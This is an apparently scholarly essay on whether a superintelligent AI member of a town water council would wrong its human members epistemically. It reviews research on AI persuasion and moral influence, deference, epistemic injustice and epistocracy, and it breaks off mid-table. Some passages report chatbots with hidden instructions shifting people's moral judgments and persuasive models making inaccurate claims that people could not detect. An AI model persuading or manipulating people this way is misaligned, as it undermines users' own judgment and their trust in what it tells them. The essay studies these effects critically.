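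The laptop dilemma may understate how much reasons matter, because everyone already knows why an extra $100 would be nice. Reasons that people hadn't thought of, like the one about the wells, might influence them more. Other studies disagree about whether reasons matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice swayed people whether or not it came with an argument, and suggests that people find dilemmas burdensome and welcome any advice that relieves the burden. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, AI advice with reasoning influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, and unexplained advice influenced them less. Many participants who had read the AI's reasoning described the first step of the loop, telling interviewers that the AI was intellectually superior because it had access to humanity's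 ethical norms and lacked emotional bias.

Conversations with AI can change people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the same people discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from total well-being, then judged the dilemma again. Each group moved towards the principle its chatbot had argued from. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and 0.98 in their inclination to maximise well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

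Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Participants may also have remembered their earlier answers to the same dilemmas and wanted to be consistent. This experiment had no group that discussed the dilemmas without AI, but repetition alone wouldn't explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot with hidden instructions argued for a lower rating when a person's first rating was above five, and for a higher rating when it was below. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and both changes remained two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no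 more convincing than a neutral one that discussed other things.

Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people give them a second time. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could explain the change in ratings. Ratings in the neutral condition averaged about 5.5, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample was small, and a larger study could test it directly.

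Some people reverse their views. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two well-known dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several from a runaway trolley, then read an AI's counterarguments. Afterward, 32 percent switched sides in one dilemma and 37 percent in the other.

In the studies of conversation and counterargument, the researchers or the participant's first answer determined which side the AI argued for. Teng's chatbot made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. The changes in people's judgments therefore can't all be corrections. People who would follow a wiser AI might follow a foolish one almost as readily, as long as it avoided obvious nonsense.

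### Persuasion and the number of claims

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. In a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

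A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and differences in later training could matter more. A system that reasons far better than people about the water might therefore be only somewhat better at persuading them. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared newer models with human persuaders. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position being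 argued, 48 percent came to agree with it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

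An honest agent could have the same effect on the council without trying to persuade anyone. If the nurse asks a question and gets thirty-seven relevant facts, she may give in because she can't assess them all before the next agenda item. However, these experiments tested opinions on policy, where facts are more useful. More facts may not settle a dispute over whether herons matter as much as an orchard.

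When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who had chatted by text with strangers, usually for about 15 minutes. A single conversation with an AI probably won't permanently change someone's outlook, but the residents would talk with the agent every week, and none of these experiments measured the effect of weekly conversations.

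### Whether people lose the skill

The best evidence that reliance on AI harms later reasoning comes from schoolroom tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomized experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those with an AI assistant did better at first, but after the researchers took it away ten to fifteen minutes later, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

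The way people use AI help seems to affect how well they learn and how well they perform without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles could ask a simulated assistant for help, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The amount of reasoning they still did themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin found something similar among 52 novice programmers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors, especially if they had used the help passively.

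No comparable experiment covers moral reasoning. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that work on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. Arithmetic may be a poor guide, because people also practise moral reasoning at home and at work. Members of a council that defers to an AI about water will still argue over who should look after an ageing parent. But moral skill might also decline without anyone noticing. Wrong answers can reveal that someone has forgotten long division, but a person who has become worse at weighing claims may feel as sure as ever.

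There is also no direct evidence for the last step, in which people's contributions weaken and others seek them less, and it may not happen. Before they had seen any advice, most people in the Ethicist experiment wanted to hear from a human, and the residents might value the birdwatcher's opinion because she is a neighbour, even if the agent knows more about birds. But a busy chair who already has the agent's answer may see little reason to call on her. An experiment could follow several such groups for a year, with and without an AI member, and record who speaks, who gets asked and whose proposals survive.

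AI can also make people better at reasoning. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention that professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. In one study of high-school mathematics, students' later unaided work suffered less when a version of GPT-4 tutored them step by step than when they used ordinary GPT-4. Conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction had not significantly faded two months later. But correcting people's beliefs may not necessarily make them better at working out the next case themselves.

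Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the elite debaters two four-hour sessions to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each stage of their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters made 54 percent more claims that could be checked. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. People may learn from a stronger party and still remain far behind it.

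None of this evidence concerns ethics. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue for a Socratic adviser, which questions people instead of telling them what to do. This would plausibly exercise their judgment, but that remains a guess until someone tests how well users reason about moral questions without the adviser.

### Hills and Enoch on moral deference

Even if the nurse defers only once and her skills stay intact, philosophers disagree about whether she has made a mistake. She can reasonably believe an astronomer about the age of the sun, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so.

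The philosopher Alison Hills explains the oddness by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words, follow other people's explanations and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. Someone who takes the same view on trust may know that the act is wrong without being able to do any of this. Hills holds that people have strong reasons to seek understanding rather than simply defer, even to a reliable adviser, because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

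Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, drawing on Hills, contrast telling someone that it's raining with pointing to the window. Both teach the listener that it's raining, but if she looks for herself, her belief no longer depends on the speaker. The agent does the second when it shows the residents how the marsh feeds the wells. If the nurse votes for the division because the agent recommends it, she can't tell the farmer why he should give up his water. She also won't know what to change next year, when the rain comes early and the hospital has opened a second ward.

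In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that someone whose actions might wrong others ought to reduce that risk. If an adviser is more reliable than she is, relying on her own judgment raises the risk, so she should defer. Enoch accepts that a person who needs to defer lacks something valuable, but denies that this justifies exposing others to a greater risk. If the accountant votes for her own plan because she wants to exercise her moral understanding, and a family unjustly loses its farm as a result, the family could fairly complain that she put her own development first.

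Enoch seems right about the vote, provided the residents have good grounds to think the agent more reliable. The loss Hills identifies is real, but it would fall on the residents themselves, while a worse decision would harm the patients and farm families. It is harder to say what counts as good grounds. People can judge a friend's moral reliability by how often they come round to her view after thinking it over. The residents could judge the agent the same way on the hospital, where they can understand its advice, but they would have to assume that it is equally reliable about the wetland. The experiments also suggest that their impression of its wisdom would depend partly on its style and how much it says. The more often they defer, the fewer judgments of their own they can compare with the agent's.

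Enoch's argument also applies most easily to one person deciding alone. If all nine residents defer, the council's ten votes reflect only one judgment, and nobody is left to notice a mistake. Each resident might be right to defer if the others were thinking for themselves, but all nine could reason this way and end up deferring together.

The capacity gap affects both arguments. Refusing to defer protects a resident's moral understanding only where she could gain some. She could gain some on the question of the hospital's share, so Hills's objection applies in full there. If the agent's reasoning about the wetland really is beyond her, refusing to defer would bring her no closer to understanding it, and Enoch's case for deferring looks stronger. But the wetland is also where she is least able to check the agent's reliability, which Enoch's case depends on.

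A resident can think for herself and still defer. She could work out a division before she sees the agent's, argue for it at the meeting, and then vote with the agent because she believes it is more likely to be right. She would keep practising, her neighbours would hear her reasons, and her vote would put the farm families at no extra risk. But if she always votes with the agent, the others may come to treat her speech as a formality.

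## What would make the exclusion an epistemic injustice

A resident whose speeches have become a formality has lost influence on the council, but that may be a misfortune that nobody wronged him by causing, like a farmer's loss of an orchard to drought. Anyone who calls it an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, has to explain what the wrong is. Philosophers have offered several accounts, which mostly agree about open contempt but differ on cases in which everyone means well, as everyone on the water council does.

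### Prejudice and missing concepts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave epistemic injustice its name in a 2007 book. Its chapter *Testimonial Injustice* describes what happens when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she is due. Her main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Tom Robinson, a black man, is on trial for rape. His lawyer proves that whoever beat the woman led with his left fist, and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him anyway.

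On Fricker's account, a hearer's duty is to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. Giving too little is a mistake, but not necessarily an injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up an academic online, sees him listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to his opinion on a debate in ethics. He is in fact an ethicist in a medical department. Fricker calls this innocent error, and she thinks it would do him no injustice even if the search had been hopelessly careless. A low estimate becomes an injustice when it comes from prejudice. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, an article about medical AI, quotes her definition of prejudice as a judgment that resists counterevidence because the person holding it is emotionally invested in it. The prejudices that concern her most are about social types, such as women or the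 working class.

Fricker explains the harm with a distinction she takes from the philosopher Edward Craig. An informant tells others something, while a source of information is a state of affairs from which others can learn something. When the birdwatcher reports forty nests, she is an informant. Her muddy boots, which show that the marsh is still wet, are a source of information. Prejudice can reduce a person from an informant to a source of information, so that others study her but no longer listen to her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker takes this so seriously because she regards the capacity to give knowledge to others as essential to human value.

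Hermeneutical injustice is different because the speaker cannot make her experience understood. Fricker's central case is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. She could not explain this properly to the official who handled her claim for unemployment benefits, because the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. A group of women including Wood coined it soon afterwards. The official need not have been prejudiced. The concept was missing because women had too little part in forming shared concepts, a background inequality that Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation.

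### Participation, exclusion and fair shares

A person can be fully believed and still have no part in a discussion. The philosopher Christopher Hookway imagines a teacher who answers a pupil's requests for information but ignores the questions she means as contributions to the debate. In this kind of injustice, called participatory injustice, the victim may supply information, but her questions and objections aren't treated as contributions. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, describes it more broadly, as barring a knower from an epistemic practice such as scientific research.

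Kristie Dotson defines epistemic exclusion as an infringement on people's agency as knowers that reduces their ability to participate in a community of knowers. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, set out two of the mechanisms she describes. In testimonial quieting, an audience fails to recognise a speaker as a knower. In testimonial smothering, speakers cut their testimony short because they expect a hostile reception. Dotson also describes contributory injustice, in which hearers insist on using concepts that don't fit what a speaker has to say, although better ones are available.

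David Coady adds a distributive conception, in which people suffer an epistemic injustice when they get less than their fair share of goods such as education and information. He sees a tension between this injustice and unfair disbelief, because if a group is ignorant about a question, even unjustly, others may be right to doubt what its members say about it. He prefers to resolve the tension by considering claims one by one. The farmers might be unjustly ignorant of how groundwater moves and also unjustly disbelieved about how much water an apple tree needs.

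### Injustice to some people and injustice to everyone

Work on AI and epistemic injustice mostly concerns people who already have less power. *Equity Bias* (2026), for example, argues that models trained on data from dominant groups diminish marginalised voices. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) begins with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its supply to a polluted river, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed their complaints, and the crisis drew national attention only after academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

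Kay and colleagues describe four ways in which generative AI can cause similar wrongs. It can repeat and amplify prejudices from its training data. People can deliberately use it to create testimonial injustices, for instance by generating offensive content about a group. A model may lack the frameworks to interpret some people's experiences, and unequal access to good models may leave some people with less knowledge than others.

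The general part of Mollema's taxonomy of epistemic injustice includes participatory and contributory injustice, the devaluing of people's intellectual work, and epistemic domination. Any of these can occur between two people or between whole groups, and can be an isolated incident or part of how a society works. For example, if a woman dismisses her flatmate's evidence that he washed the dishes because she has decided that he never cleans up, she does him an isolated injustice that doesn't depend on any wider oppression. Mollema adds a form for AI, "generative hermeneutical erasure", which Mollema describes as the gradual loss of non-Western ways of making sense of the world because the outlook in language models' output appears to come from no particular standpoint.

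In all these cases some people lose out compared with other people, usually because of a defect that a better system might not have. On the water council the gap is between the agent and all nine residents, and any improvement in the agent's reasoning widens it. The two kinds of harm can still overlap. The accountant's talk of costs may fit the agent's terms better than the farmer's talk of his land, so the farmer could be worse off than the accountant even as the whole group loses influence.

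Epistemic domination is closer to the council's situation. Keith Harris defines it as a relation in which one party can control what evidence is available to another, and an AI agent that draws up the shortlist has some of this control. Harris does not think such control is always unjust. Parents have it over their children, who usually benefit. Unlike children, however, the residents could not expect to outgrow the agent's control.

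Lykhatskyi (2025), in a study of the legal status of artificial superintelligence, applies the term directly to humans in general. On this view, a superintelligent agent's cognitive advantage creates a new kind of epistemic injustice that leaves humans unable to take part in moral decisions as equals. This claim is much stronger than the others because it treats the asymmetry alone as sufficient for injustice. The older definitions require something more, such as prejudice or an unfair distribution. Philosophers wrote them for relations between people, so they need some adapting to apply to the council.

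### Four versions of the water council

The adapted definitions disagree about when the agent's treatment of the residents is unjust.

| What the AI agent does | Testimonial | Hermeneutical | Participatory | Exclusion | Distributive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts residents because they are human | Yes, if the discount resists evidence | No | Only if it ignores their questions too | Yes | No |
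| Discounts them because of an accurate record of errors | No | No | Only if it ignores their questions too | Doubtful | If someone unfairly kept them uninformed |
| Has no terms for a resident's concern | No | If residents had too little part in forming the terms | Possibly | Yes, if the gap persists | No |
| Asks for data and never for objections | Only if prejudice is the reason | No | Yes | Yes | No |

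Suppose one of the farmers has written down the river's height every morning for twenty years, and the agent gives his log little weight because a human kept it. This could be testimonial injustice, or the agent may simply know that people often misread gauges. Fricker accepts that hearers have to rely on generalisations about groups, and that this can be entirely proper. If the agent gives the log more weight once the farmer shows that it matches the electronic gauge, it was using a generalisation, but if it still discounts him, it is doing what a prejudiced hearer does.

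Even then, Fricker's definition does not quite fit, because it attributes resistance to evidence to an emotional investment, and the agent may have no emotions. It seems reasonable to drop that requirement, since the farmer's complaint is that good evidence made no difference, and it would be the same whether the cause was hatred or a badly chosen number in the system. "Human" is also an odd social type, because nobody loses credibility among humans for being human. It could become a relevant type once a nonhuman party has the power to judge what people say.

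People may do something similar to AI systems. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users treat what chatbots tell them as testimony, by checking it, arguing with it and accepting corrections, but dismiss whatever a chatbot reports about its own inner states. Petruzella argues that this has the structure of testimonial injustice, because users discount the reports on the basis of a category, but leaves open whether any AI system has inner states that could make dismissal a wrong to it. Users have a reason to treat the two kinds of claim differently. Training shapes what a system says about itself, and nobody can check a report of an inner state against the world as they can check a date. Petruzella accepts this difference but thinks it doesn't justify a blanket dismissal. That seems fair, though the argument shows a fault in people's reasoning more clearly than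 an injustice.

The residents have a weaker claim of injustice if the agent discounts their testimony because of an accurate record of their reliability. Quaresmini and colleagues measure testimonial injustice as a deficit, the speaker's reliability minus the credibility a hearer gives her. If the farmer's readings are right 95 percent of the time and the agent treats them as 70 percent reliable, the deficit is 25 points. If the accountant's forecasts of household water use have been right 60 percent of the time and the agent's estimate matches that, the deficit is zero. She may find this humiliating, but on Fricker's account the agent has judged her as a hearer should.

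The agent would not help the accountant by giving her forecasts extra credit so that she felt included. Fricker describes a professor who shows a draft to an admiring junior colleague before a conference. The colleague gives her too much benefit of the doubt, so his comments are too gentle and she goes into the conference with mistakes he might have caught. Extra credit would likewise leave the accountant's mistakes uncorrected, and it might also leave the hospital short of water.

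The agent can keep an accurate record of people's errors more easily on some subjects than on others. It can check a forecast against the meter, but it has no such check for the claim that the valley owes more to its patients than to its herons. If it counts the nurse as mistaken whenever she disagrees with its own moral judgments, its record shows only how often they disagree. A record of errors is also of little use in judging people's questions. Someone with a terrible forecasting record can still ask a good question, such as what happens to the wells in August. If the agent stopped listening to the accountant's questions because her forecasts were poor, it would be using the record to judge something the record doesn't measure.

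A poor track record can also result from injustice. If the water company had refused for years to publish its well readings, the accountant's forecasts would be poor because the company had kept information from her. The agent would be right to discount them, but she would still have a complaint against the company, which is the tension Coady noticed. Her complaint would not extend to errors caused by the limits of human reasoning, since nobody withheld greater reasoning ability from her.

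The agent may also lack terms for what a resident is trying to say. One farmer tells the council that if he let his grandmother's trees die, he would be breaking faith with her. The agent's analysis has entries for income, jobs, food and attachment to property. It files his remark under attachment to property, but he says that isn't what he meant. This fits what Kay and colleagues call "generative hermeneutical ignorance", which occurs when an AI system lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand human experiences. Risk scores can cause a similar problem, and Kay and colleagues cite Giorgia Pozzi's argument that software which predicts opioid misuse determines what "addiction" means for a patient's diagnosis, without human intervention.

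Whether this is an injustice depends on why the term is missing. On Fricker's account, it is an injustice only if the farmer had an unfairly small part in forming the concepts that the agent uses. That might be true if the agent's developers never consulted farmers, but it is less obvious if the agent learned from an enormous body of human writing in which grandmothers and trees often appear. It would be contributory injustice if the agent could have used his concept but refused to. If the agent tried to use it and failed, he would have reason to be frustrated, but perhaps nobody would be to blame.

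Hermeneutical injustice covers only part of the capacity gap. It concerns people who cannot make their own experience understood, while the residents' main difficulty is that they cannot understand the agent. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that humans could not have dreamed of. If so, the residents would lack concepts for some of what the agent was considering, but they could still describe their own lives as well as before. The gap could lead to hermeneutical injustice indirectly. If the council began to keep its minutes in the agent's terms, the farmer would eventually have to phrase his complaint as a matter of property to get it on the agenda.

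In the remaining version, the agent asks the nurse how many patients she has and the birdwatcher how many nests she has counted, and it believes their answers, but nobody asks what they think of the proposal. Fricker's distinction doesn't identify this fault, because the residents tell the agent things and it believes them, which makes them informants in her sense. Hookway's account does identify it, because the residents are like the pupil whose questions never count, and their excellent credibility doesn't change that. Prejudice might explain the omission, but a wish to save time might equally explain it. This is the easiest of the four faults to correct, because the chair can start asking for objections at the next meeting.

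### Inequality without prejudice

The original council has none of these faults. The agent there judges the residents' reliability correctly, understands what they tell it and welcomes objections. The residents still can't follow its reasoning about the wetland, so they can't tell whether their objections are any good. If that is an injustice, the capacity gap must be enough to produce one.

A comparison with car repair suggests that a gap in knowledge isn't in itself an epistemic injustice. In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, Holm and Ploug (2024) respond to a proposal that doctors and patients should reason together about the advice of AI systems. They point out that a car mechanic, who needs four and a half years to become fully trained and certified in Denmark, knows far more about gearboxes than most customers do. The mechanic does the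 customer no injustice by giving a very simplified account of why the car won't go into reverse. Customers can drop the car off in the morning, rely on the mechanic's skill and collect it in the evening.

Holm and Ploug allow that a mechanic can wrong a customer. If he dismissed her description of how the car behaves, that would be testimonial injustice. He would also act badly if he refused to explain his diagnosis when she asked, or did not respond properly when she politely disputed it. But he has no duty to involve her in the reasoning.

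Hummel reaches a similar view of medical AI. Clinicians may give too much weight to a machine's output (automation bias) and so too little to what the patient tells them. That may be bad medicine, but calling it epistemic injustice in Fricker's sense requires showing that prejudice caused it. Hummel also cites Morten Byskov's condition that people suffer epistemic injustice only if they have relevant knowledge. Passengers have a deep interest in a plane being flown safely, but that does not entitle them to a say in how to fly it.

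In these examples, the goal is not under discussion. The customer wants a car that reverses, and she can check whether she has one on the way home. The passengers have no say in flying the plane, but they chose where to go. The nine residents are trying to decide what the valley should aim for, and the farmer has relevant knowledge, including what it would mean to lose his trees. Byskov's condition therefore excludes the residents from much less than it does the passengers, though it may still exclude them from the parts of the argument about rainfall and risk.

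Holm and Ploug's requirements also pose a difficulty for the comparison. A customer who asks about the gearbox can follow a longer explanation if she has the patience, or take it to another mechanic. When the residents ask the agent for a longer explanation, they get one but understand no better. They can dispute the proposal, but they have no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. They therefore have the options of explanation and dispute that Holm and Ploug require, but neither option still serves its purpose. Holm and Ploug deny that an explanation succeeds merely by establishing trust, since a professional could then mention only what makes a system look trustworthy. By the same reasoning, the agent's short explanation does not succeed just because it satisfied the council.

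The example of the mechanic shows that unequal knowledge need not be unjust. It is less helpful when the inequality makes the usual protections useless and the decision is about what a community should aim for.

### Injustice without a prejudiced person

Fricker's critics have long argued that injustice can come from institutional arrangements as well as from individual hearers. Elizabeth Anderson considers institutions that use signs of education to decide whom to believe. Each official may judge reasonably, but if a group has had unfairly poor schooling, its members will repeatedly get less credibility. Fricker has taken up the idea, describing in a keynote summary for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference how the notion of testimonial injustice has grown to include a structural phenomenon as well as single exchanges.

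A parole case shows how this can happen with software. Kay and colleagues report an analysis by John Symons and Ramón Alvarado of a prisoner who was wrongly denied parole because of COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool from the Loomis case. He gave his human supervisors evidence for his case but remained in prison, though the supervisors may have had nothing against him. Symons and Alvarado argue that ignorance of the tool's inner workings made its unjust decisions harder to contest and facilitated the epistemic injustice. The water council's problem is harder because publishing everything, which would have helped the prisoner, would not help the residents.

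Structural accounts of epistemic injustice don't require a prejudiced individual, but they do require an unfair arrangement, such as the unequal schools in Anderson's example. The capacity gap begins with the limits of the human brain, which are not the result of any human arrangement.

However, people built the agent, offered it to the town and decided that questions about the valley's future should go to a council that includes it. A misfortune starts to look like an injustice when people foresee it, could reasonably avoid it and bring it about anyway. Similarly, a town that holds its meetings in a form that residents with intellectual disabilities can't follow has chosen that form, although it didn't cause their disabilities.

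This reply needs a limit, because towns also choose to hire hydrologists and nobody calls that unjust. The choice wrongs the residents only if they had a claim to take part effectively in the decision. They plausibly have one when the council decides whose livelihood to sacrifice, but not when it decides which brand of pump to buy. Their complaint is also much weaker if the nine residents seated the agent freely, knowing they might not be able to follow it and able to remove it later, than if the state government gave it to them. Even then, a farm family that was outvoted or had no vote did not choose the agent.

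In AI development more generally, the people who make the decisions rarely have to live with the consequences. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) examines definitions of artificial general intelligence, AI that would match humans across most tasks, and finds that most come from people with relatively more power over the technology's future. Those more likely to be harmed by it have little say in how it is defined. This exclusion occurs among humans, before any AI agent takes part in decisions.

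On this reasoning, Lykhatskyi's claim is too strong if it means that the asymmetry is unjust by itself. The residents would suffer no injustice from living near a mind greater than theirs. They could suffer one if people used that mind to settle matters in which the residents had a claim to take part, when the town could have kept them effectively involved without giving up too much. Dotson's account fits that case best, because it does not require prejudice and its test is whether an infringement has reduced people's ability to participate.

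### Who the wrongdoer would be

Although the agent is the obvious candidate for blame, it may not be the kind of thing that can be held responsible for what it does. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) offers a way to criticise it without blaming it. An algorithm may be unjustly structured as a knower, for example because it privileges the perspectives, knowledge and ethics of colonisers. The same description would fit an agent that discounted the farmer's log because a human wrote it, and the people who trained the agent could still be to blame. They would be less to blame if they had tested for the fault and missed it than if they had never tested for it.

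The residents can also wrong one another. Kay and colleagues point out that testimonial injustice involving algorithms requires too much credibility for the machine as well as too little for the person. The nurse, for example, may wrong the birdwatcher by no longer listening to her because the agent disagrees with her. Fricker denies that giving someone too much credibility normally does anyone an injustice, partly because credibility is not a scarce good that people have to divide. Quaresmini and colleagues reply that attention is scarce on online platforms, so unearned credibility for some users can directly disadvantage others. Attention is also scarce in a council meeting, where nobody hears from the birdwatcher while the members discuss the agent's amendments. The nurse's deference may be an innocent error if the agent's record is good, but it is harder to excuse if the subject is nesting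 herons and the birdwatcher has thirty years of notes.

If the residents are asked only for data, whoever set the rules of the meeting is responsible. If the capacity gap itself excludes them, responsibility is more widely spread. The developers made a general tool and did not choose this council. The town chose the tool but did not make it incomprehensible. Each resident who defers may have good reasons, as Enoch's argument about moral deference suggests. Perhaps none of them has done anything very wrong, and the injustice, if there is one, lies in the arrangement. The farmer would still have a remedy, because the town can change the arrangement without finding anyone guilty, but he would have a weaker claim to an apology.

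Showing that the exclusion is an epistemic injustice would not settle whether it is wrong overall either. Hummel argues that people who accuse medical AI of epistemic injustice should show both that the injustice is present and that it makes the system's effects undesirable overall, because other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh it. Suppose that the residents could keep an effective part in the decision only by choosing among plans simple enough for them to follow, and that the best of those plans would leave the dialysis ward without water for a week in September. The residents would have a real complaint if they were shut out, but the patients would have a more urgent complaint if the ward lost its water.

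## Whether better judgment would give AI the right to decide

The dialysis patients might go further and ask why the residents should have a vote at all. If the agent's plan keeps the ward supplied in September and the residents' plans don't, the patients could agree that shutting people out wrongs them and still want the best judge to decide. That would be epistocracy, rule by those who know more. Rost describes the political scientist Robert Dahl's objection that ruling this way would take more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has ever shown. An agent that judged better than everyone else might escape this objection, which relies on human failings.

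### From expert to boss

The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, an essay from 1993, sets out the argument for expert rule in three steps:

- Claims about what a community ought to do are often true or false.
- A few people know these truths much better than the rest.
- Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

In the valley, this means that some ways of dividing the water are better than others, the agent knows best which ones are better, and so the agent should decide.

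Many people would reject the first step of the argument because they think politics has no right answers, only preferences. Estlund thinks this is a poor defence of democracy, because it relies on a theory of value that philosophers will probably never agree on. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) also uses "true" in a minimal sense, so that anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust already accepts that this is true. The second step is hard to deny in the valley, where we assume that the agent reasons better than the residents.

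Estlund therefore attacks the third step. He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid things by command, and he denies that expertise confers it. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, accepts this point on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it.

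A government's authority can't come from consent, since most citizens never gave it. To show why it can't come from expertise either, Estlund supposes that one religion is true. If those who know the truth should rule, its followers should rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. He thinks such doubts matter morally even when they are mistaken. On his view, a justification for power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, don't qualify, but many false views do. The farmer who thinks the wetland matters only because people enjoy it may be wrong, but he is neither crazy nor vicious. If the agent's claim to moral expertise assumes that he is wrong, he can reasonably reject that claim.

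In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund guesses that no invidious comparison between those who know and those who don't would be acceptable in this way. An AI agent might be more acceptable than a human elite, since a farmer can admit that the agent knows more than he does without admitting that the accountant does. But the residents could still reasonably disagree about which AI system to trust. Systems from different companies might give different answers about the wetland, and each resident might prefer the system whose answer is closest to their own view.

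Brennan thinks the case for epistocracy needs only the claim that incompetent people have no right to exercise power over others. A dialysis patient could make this complaint about the nine residents, and it is a serious one, because she can ask what makes them boss too. But it wouldn't justify putting the agent in charge, because someone would still have to show that the agent may rule her, and that would raise Estlund's objection again. The complaint also needs a standard of competence, and if the standard is the agent's own ability, no human could ever be fit to govern.

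Estlund thinks accuracy matters. A coin flip would treat everyone equally, but nobody would accept laws made that way, so part of democracy's authority must come from its tendency to get things right. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, but he would have no reason to respect random verdicts. Estlund likewise holds that democracy has to do better than chance and be the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures. He allows that an unacceptable procedure might be more accurate still, and the size of that difference might matter to a patient.

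### How much each vote should weigh

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2012) discusses John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated people extra votes. Mill thought the wiser of two people had a claim to more weight, but he saw that it was difficult to tell who was wiser. If everyone's reliability were known, the right number of extra votes could be calculated. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the rule in the early 1980s, as did Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman.

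Suppose the council must choose between two plans, one of them right, and has no prior reason to favour either. A resident who is right 60 percent of the time is 1.5 times as likely to vote for the right plan as for the wrong one, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her plan by 1.5. If all nine residents agree and their errors are independent, the odds that their plan is right are about 38 to 1. The vote of an agent that is right 95 percent of the time gives odds of only 19 to 1, so if all nine residents disagree with the agent, they are more likely to be right. If the agent is right 98 percent of the time, its vote gives odds of 49 to 1, and the council would do better to follow it even if all nine disagreed with it.

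Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the multiplication into addition. The vote of someone who is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). Each resident's vote has a weight of 0.405, and the nine votes together have a weight of 3.65. The agent's vote has a weight of 2.94 if it is right 95 percent of the time and 3.89 if it is right 98 percent of the time. The table compares this rule with giving each voter one vote and settling ties by a coin flip.

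| How often the AI is right | AI's weight | Residents needed to outvote it under the weighted rule | Council is right, one vote each | Council is right, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 6 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
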